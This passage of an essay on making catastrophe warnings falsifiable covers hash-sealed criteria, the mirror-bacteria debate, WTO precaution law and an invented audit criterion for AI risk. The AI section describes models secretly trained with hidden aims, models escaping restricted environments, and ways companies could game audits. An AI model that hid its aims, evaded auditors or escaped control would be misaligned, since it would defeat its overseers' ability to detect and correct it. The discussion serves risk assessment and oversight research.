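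Both results are even harder to apply to one-off catastrophes. The swan contract needs a long series of observations, and the reply needs an informative test that somebody can afford to run, which a practically unfalsifiable warning lacks. If someone promises that humanity will survive and is wrong, nobody will be left to fine them. A warner also has only a limited reputation to lose, and may gain fame or donations years before any fine. So naming a criterion doesn't prove that a warner knows anything. A criterion is more useful when the warner is honest, because listeners can learn from it what the warner expects.

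### Wording that answers each fear

An honest warner who fears for their reputation can promise to lower the estimate by a stated amount instead of withdrawing the warning. Going from 20% to 14% is less humiliating than recanting, so the loss L in the earlier payoff model shrinks. The warner may pick a reduction too small to matter. Listeners can check for this by asking for the two probabilities used to calculate it, but they can't do much about opponents who report any reduction as a surrender.

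If a hazard may change, the person warning of it can name the system or strain that the criterion covers and add an expiry date. The WHO's declarations under the 42-day Ebola rule would have misled fewer people if each had named the chain of infection it covered. An expiry date suits a claim about one system, but not a forecast about all future AI. Someone who expects to put the risk of catastrophe back at 20% next year should not lower it to 5% today, because today's forecast should already account for the changes they expect. Developers also update AI models without renaming them, so somebody has to decide when a tested model has become a new one.

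Someone who warns of catastrophe can make a criterion harder to game by requiring good results on several indicators. Suppose a company with a dangerous system could fake a good result on any one indicator 30% of the time, while a safe system would get a good result without faking 90% of the time.

| Rule | Dangerous system passes | Safe system passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
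| One indicator | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Two of three | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| All three | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.04 |

Requiring a system to pass all three indicators makes a pass far more informative, but a safe system would then fail more than a quarter of the time. These figures also depend on the indicators being independent. If one company supplies the data for all three, it may be able to fake all three as easily as one.

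To address the remaining fear, about who would judge the result, both sides need to accept a judge beforehand. Even the automatic trigger for swine flu would have needed one. The loser may still reject the verdict, as Anthony Watts did.

### Sealing a criterion

A warner who thinks opponents would fake or hide a published sign can commit to the sign without revealing it. Scientists once did this with anagrams. In 1676 Robert Hooke published the letters "ceiiinosssttuv", and two years later he revealed that they spelled the Latin for "as the extension, so the force", his law of springs. But the same letters can often be rearranged into more than one sentence, so an anagram leaves its author some room to change the claim later.

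A hash function makes a much tighter one. It turns any text into a short string, its digital fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 produces 64 characters, and changing a single comma changes the fingerprint completely. Cryptographers designed it so that nobody could practically recover the text from the fingerprint or find a second text with the same fingerprint.

The warner writes the criterion, adds a long random string at the end, and runs the result through the function. They publish only the fingerprint, somewhere that records the date. Later, they release the text and the random string, and anyone can run the function again to check that the fingerprints match. Without the random string, an opponent could guess the criterion by trying millions of likely sentences until one matched.

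Publishing the fingerprint of a sealed criterion proves that the warner wrote it before the event, but not that they wrote only one. A dishonest warner could seal ten contradictory criteria and reveal only the one that best matched events, or reveal none. Publishing every fingerprint in one place, with a promised opening date, makes this harder. A journal or lawyer who holds a copy can release it if the warner doesn't.

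A sealed criterion earns little credit until the warner opens it, and nobody else can correct it before then, so it makes sense to seal only the parts an opponent could exploit. A warner could publish the date, the judge and the size of the change, and seal the exact tasks in a test.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists from ten countries warned against creating mirror bacteria, which don't yet exist. Many of the molecules in living things can take two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argued that immune systems, predators and the viruses that kill bacteria would mostly fail to recognise or digest such a bacterium, and that it might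 spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

Most of the group had been sceptical at first, and some members had long hoped to make mirror bacteria. They thought the ability to do so was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers".

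This comes closer to a disconfirmation criterion than most warnings do, but it specifies no experiment, threshold or judge. Researchers, funders and policymakers later signed a statement, quoted by Think Global Health, that opposes mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks." A danger can be severe without being extraordinary, so the second wording arguably requires more reassurance than the first.

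In May 2026, Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues published some reassuring evidence in *Ecological constraints to mirror life*, which modelled how mirror organisms would compete with natural ones. Mirror bacteria would struggle to use most of the food around them, and the team concluded from the models that these bacteria were "highly unlikely" to become widely established. Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* said that natural cells would outcompete mirror cells in the wild.

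In *Comment on "Ecological constraints to mirror life"* (July 2026), Agashe, Binder and colleagues objected that the result depends on what kills the bacteria. In many of the models, mirror and natural bacteria die at the same rate. When predators attack only natural bacteria, the models show that mirror bacteria can invade. Pla-Mauri and colleagues had treated this as a special case that applies mainly to degraded ecosystems or unusually strong predators. Agashe and colleagues replied that such predation is normal in surface waters, living soils and animal tissues.

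Some invented figures show what the two sides would need to measure. Say that bacteria in a lake divide and die at the same rate, 1.0 per day, so their numbers stay steady. A mirror version divides at only 0.5 per day because it can use less of the food. If viruses and predators that can't harm the mirror version cause 60% of the ordinary bacteria's deaths, the mirror version dies at 0.4 per day and spreads. If they cause 30%, it dies at 0.7 per day and disappears. In this simple case, mirror bacteria spread whenever the share of deaths they escape is larger than the share of growth they lose.

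Researchers can estimate both shares, the growth lost and the deaths escaped, without building a mirror bacterium. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, advise against direct experiments but suggest growing ordinary bacteria on mirror-image nutrients as a stand-in for mirror bacteria on ordinary ones. They also want to know how far predators, rival microbes and immune defences depend on handedness. Cooper signed the 2024 warning, and he and the other signatories could say that they would lower their estimate of ecological spread by a stated amount if the growth lost exceeded the deaths escaped in, for example, soil, seawater and fresh water. They would need to exclude mirror bacteria engineered to eat natural sugars, a possibility that Agashe and colleagues point out.

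The danger of infection would remain, and the evidence for it is also mixed. Cooper and Sweere list defences that might still work, such as cells that swallow foreign particles without recognising them. Two existing antibiotic families should also remain effective. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* cites a vaccine that produced antibodies against mirror-type amino acids in the coat of the anthrax bacterium. But Cooper and Sweere compare mirror infection to two inherited immune disorders that kill at least 40% of patients despite aggressive treatment, and they expect mirror bacteria to disable more of the immune system than either disorder does. The simulations in *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* also support the warning.

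Nobody is responsible for judging this evidence. Five of the six people who wrote the July comment had signed the original warning, so although they may well be right about the models, they are judging evidence against their own case. A more neutral body, the US National Academies, held a workshop in September 2025 at the request of a fund whose advisers include eleven of the signatories. According to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), attendees held a variety of views and said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking. One signatory, James Smith, called for unambiguous technical milestones at which research would stop for a review. The proceedings record individual opinions and draw no overall conclusion.

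The vagueness has done little harm so far. Adamala and colleagues expect few benefits from mirror bacteria because chemists can make useful mirror molecules in other ways, so people give up little by waiting for better evidence. People who ask for a halt to AI development are asking others to give up far more, so they have a stronger reason to say what would end the halt.

### A precaution with a duty to review

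Trade law has a rule meant to keep precautions from outlasting the reasons for them. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from disease, pests and unsafe food. Countries normally need scientific evidence for such rules, but Article 5.7 lets them adopt provisional measures without enough evidence. Training material from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, lists four conditions: the evidence must be insufficient, and the country must use the information available, seek more, and review the measure within a reasonable time.

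Japan failed to meet the last two. It banned American walnuts and several American fruits that might carry the codling moth, unless exporters fumigated them by a method Japan had approved. According to the WTO's summary of the April 1997 American complaint, Japan required separate tests of the treatment for each variety, even if it had already worked on other varieties of the same product. Japan worried that a new variety might respond differently.

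In the WTO's *Japan* (1999), the Appellate Body, which then heard appeals in trade disputes, rejected Japan's defence under Article 5.7. The information Japan had gathered did not address whether variety made any difference to the treatment. Japan had also had four years since the agreement took effect to collect this evidence, which was fairly easy to get. The judges declined to set a general time limit. They held that a reasonable period depends on the case, including how hard the missing information is to get.

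Japan's argument resembles the claim that no test of one AI model can reassure anyone about the next. The ruling suggests it is fair to ask whether the warner has looked for evidence that the differences between versions matter. Successive AI models probably differ in more important ways than varieties of apple do, but researchers can investigate those differences too.

A second dispute, over a bacterial disease of apple trees, limited when countries can use the article. Japan lost in 2003 because plenty of evidence already pointed to a negligible risk. Some remaining uncertainty did not make the evidence insufficient. Prevost (2005) calls the decision a landmark and describes the article's requirements as "rigorous, yet realistic".

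Article 5.7 requires a country to keep looking for evidence, but not to say in advance what finding would end its precaution. It also gave opponents a court where they could complain, but the Appellate Body lost the ability to hear new appeals in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new members. Someone who warns of catastrophe and names a permanent institution to judge the warning should also name a substitute.

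### A specimen for AI

The following criterion and its numbers are invented. It tests one step in the argument for catastrophe, the claim that people would fail to notice that an AI model had dangerous aims.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Warning | "I put at 20% the chance that AI agents will escape their developers' control and kill at least a million people by the end of 2035." |
| Observation | "Engineers take the most capable model in use inside each of three named companies and make 40 copies of each. They secretly train 20 of the 40 to pursue a hidden aim. For every model, outside auditors identify at least 18 of those 20 and wrongly accuse no more than 2 of the others. In the six months before the audit, no model from these companies leaves a restricted test environment without permission." |
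| Date | "The audit takes place between July and December 2027. The result expires at the end of 2028, when I will publish a new estimate." |
| Size of change | "If all of this happens, I will lower my estimate to 14%. If any of it does not, I will raise it to 22%." |
| Exclusions | "The result covers only the models tested. It is void if a company learns the hidden aims beforehand. A company that refuses to take part counts as failing." |
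| Judge | "I choose one panel member, a named critic chooses another, and those two choose a third. A majority decides within 60 days and publishes its reasons." |

The sizes of these changes come from Bayes' rule. The warner thinks the companies have a 20% chance of passing if the warning is right and a 30% chance if it is wrong. The overall chance of a pass is then 28%. Weighted by the chance of each result, the warner's estimates after a pass and after a failure average to the present 20% chance that the warning is right. A pass lowers the estimate only modestly because models built after 2027 may behave differently.

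An exercise like this is feasible on a small scale. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams of researchers to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, did not.

For a warner worried about reputation, that 28% risk is too high in the payoff model if a met criterion lowers the warner's payoff by 10, but acceptable if it lowers it by 5. The smaller loss seems more likely, because the warner would still be warning of a 14% chance of catastrophe. Opponents would probably still announce that the warner had backed down.

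A more serious objection is that the result could reassure people too soon. The tested models would be out of date within months, and a government might take "14%" as permission to stop monitoring. The audit might also miss the real danger, because engineers planted the hidden aims, and an aim that developed by itself during ordinary training could be harder to find. The audit would then resemble the model rocket flight in which the Moon stands still. The warner has allowed for this by assuming that the companies have a fair chance of passing even if the warning is right. A critic who thinks planted aims are a good substitute can argue for a larger reduction.

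Companies could game almost every part of the criterion. One might submit a weaker model than its best, or train its models to confess the kinds of aims that auditors usually plant. The warner could keep the list of aims secret and publish a cryptographic hash of it. The clause about restricted environments is harder to protect, because it gives companies a reason to stop looking for escapes. The panel would need to inspect their logs, and employees would need a safe way to contact it.

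However, the panel cannot force a company to give it access. Counting a refusal as a failure stops companies from avoiding a bad result by refusing, but it also lets the warner raise an estimate when a company is only protecting its trade secrets. The named critic may decline to take part, and the first two members may never agree on a third. Either side could prevent a verdict unless there is a deadline for choosing the panel and a substitute who steps in if they miss it.

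The thresholds also cause a problem. With three models and two counts for each, the auditors must meet a threshold six times. Auditors who judged each copy correctly 90% of the time would manage that only about one time in ten, while auditors who were right 95% of the time would manage it about six times in ten. A near miss would therefore be weak evidence about the danger, but the criterion counts it the same as a complete failure. The warner could fix this by tying the size of the change to the auditors' score, though the criterion would then be too long for most newspapers to print in full.

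A warner who knows nothing about AI could sign the specimen too, and the penalty for being wrong is a drop of six percentage points. One such promise therefore doesn't show that a warner understands the danger, but twenty of them, each with a probability attached, would give listeners a record to score.
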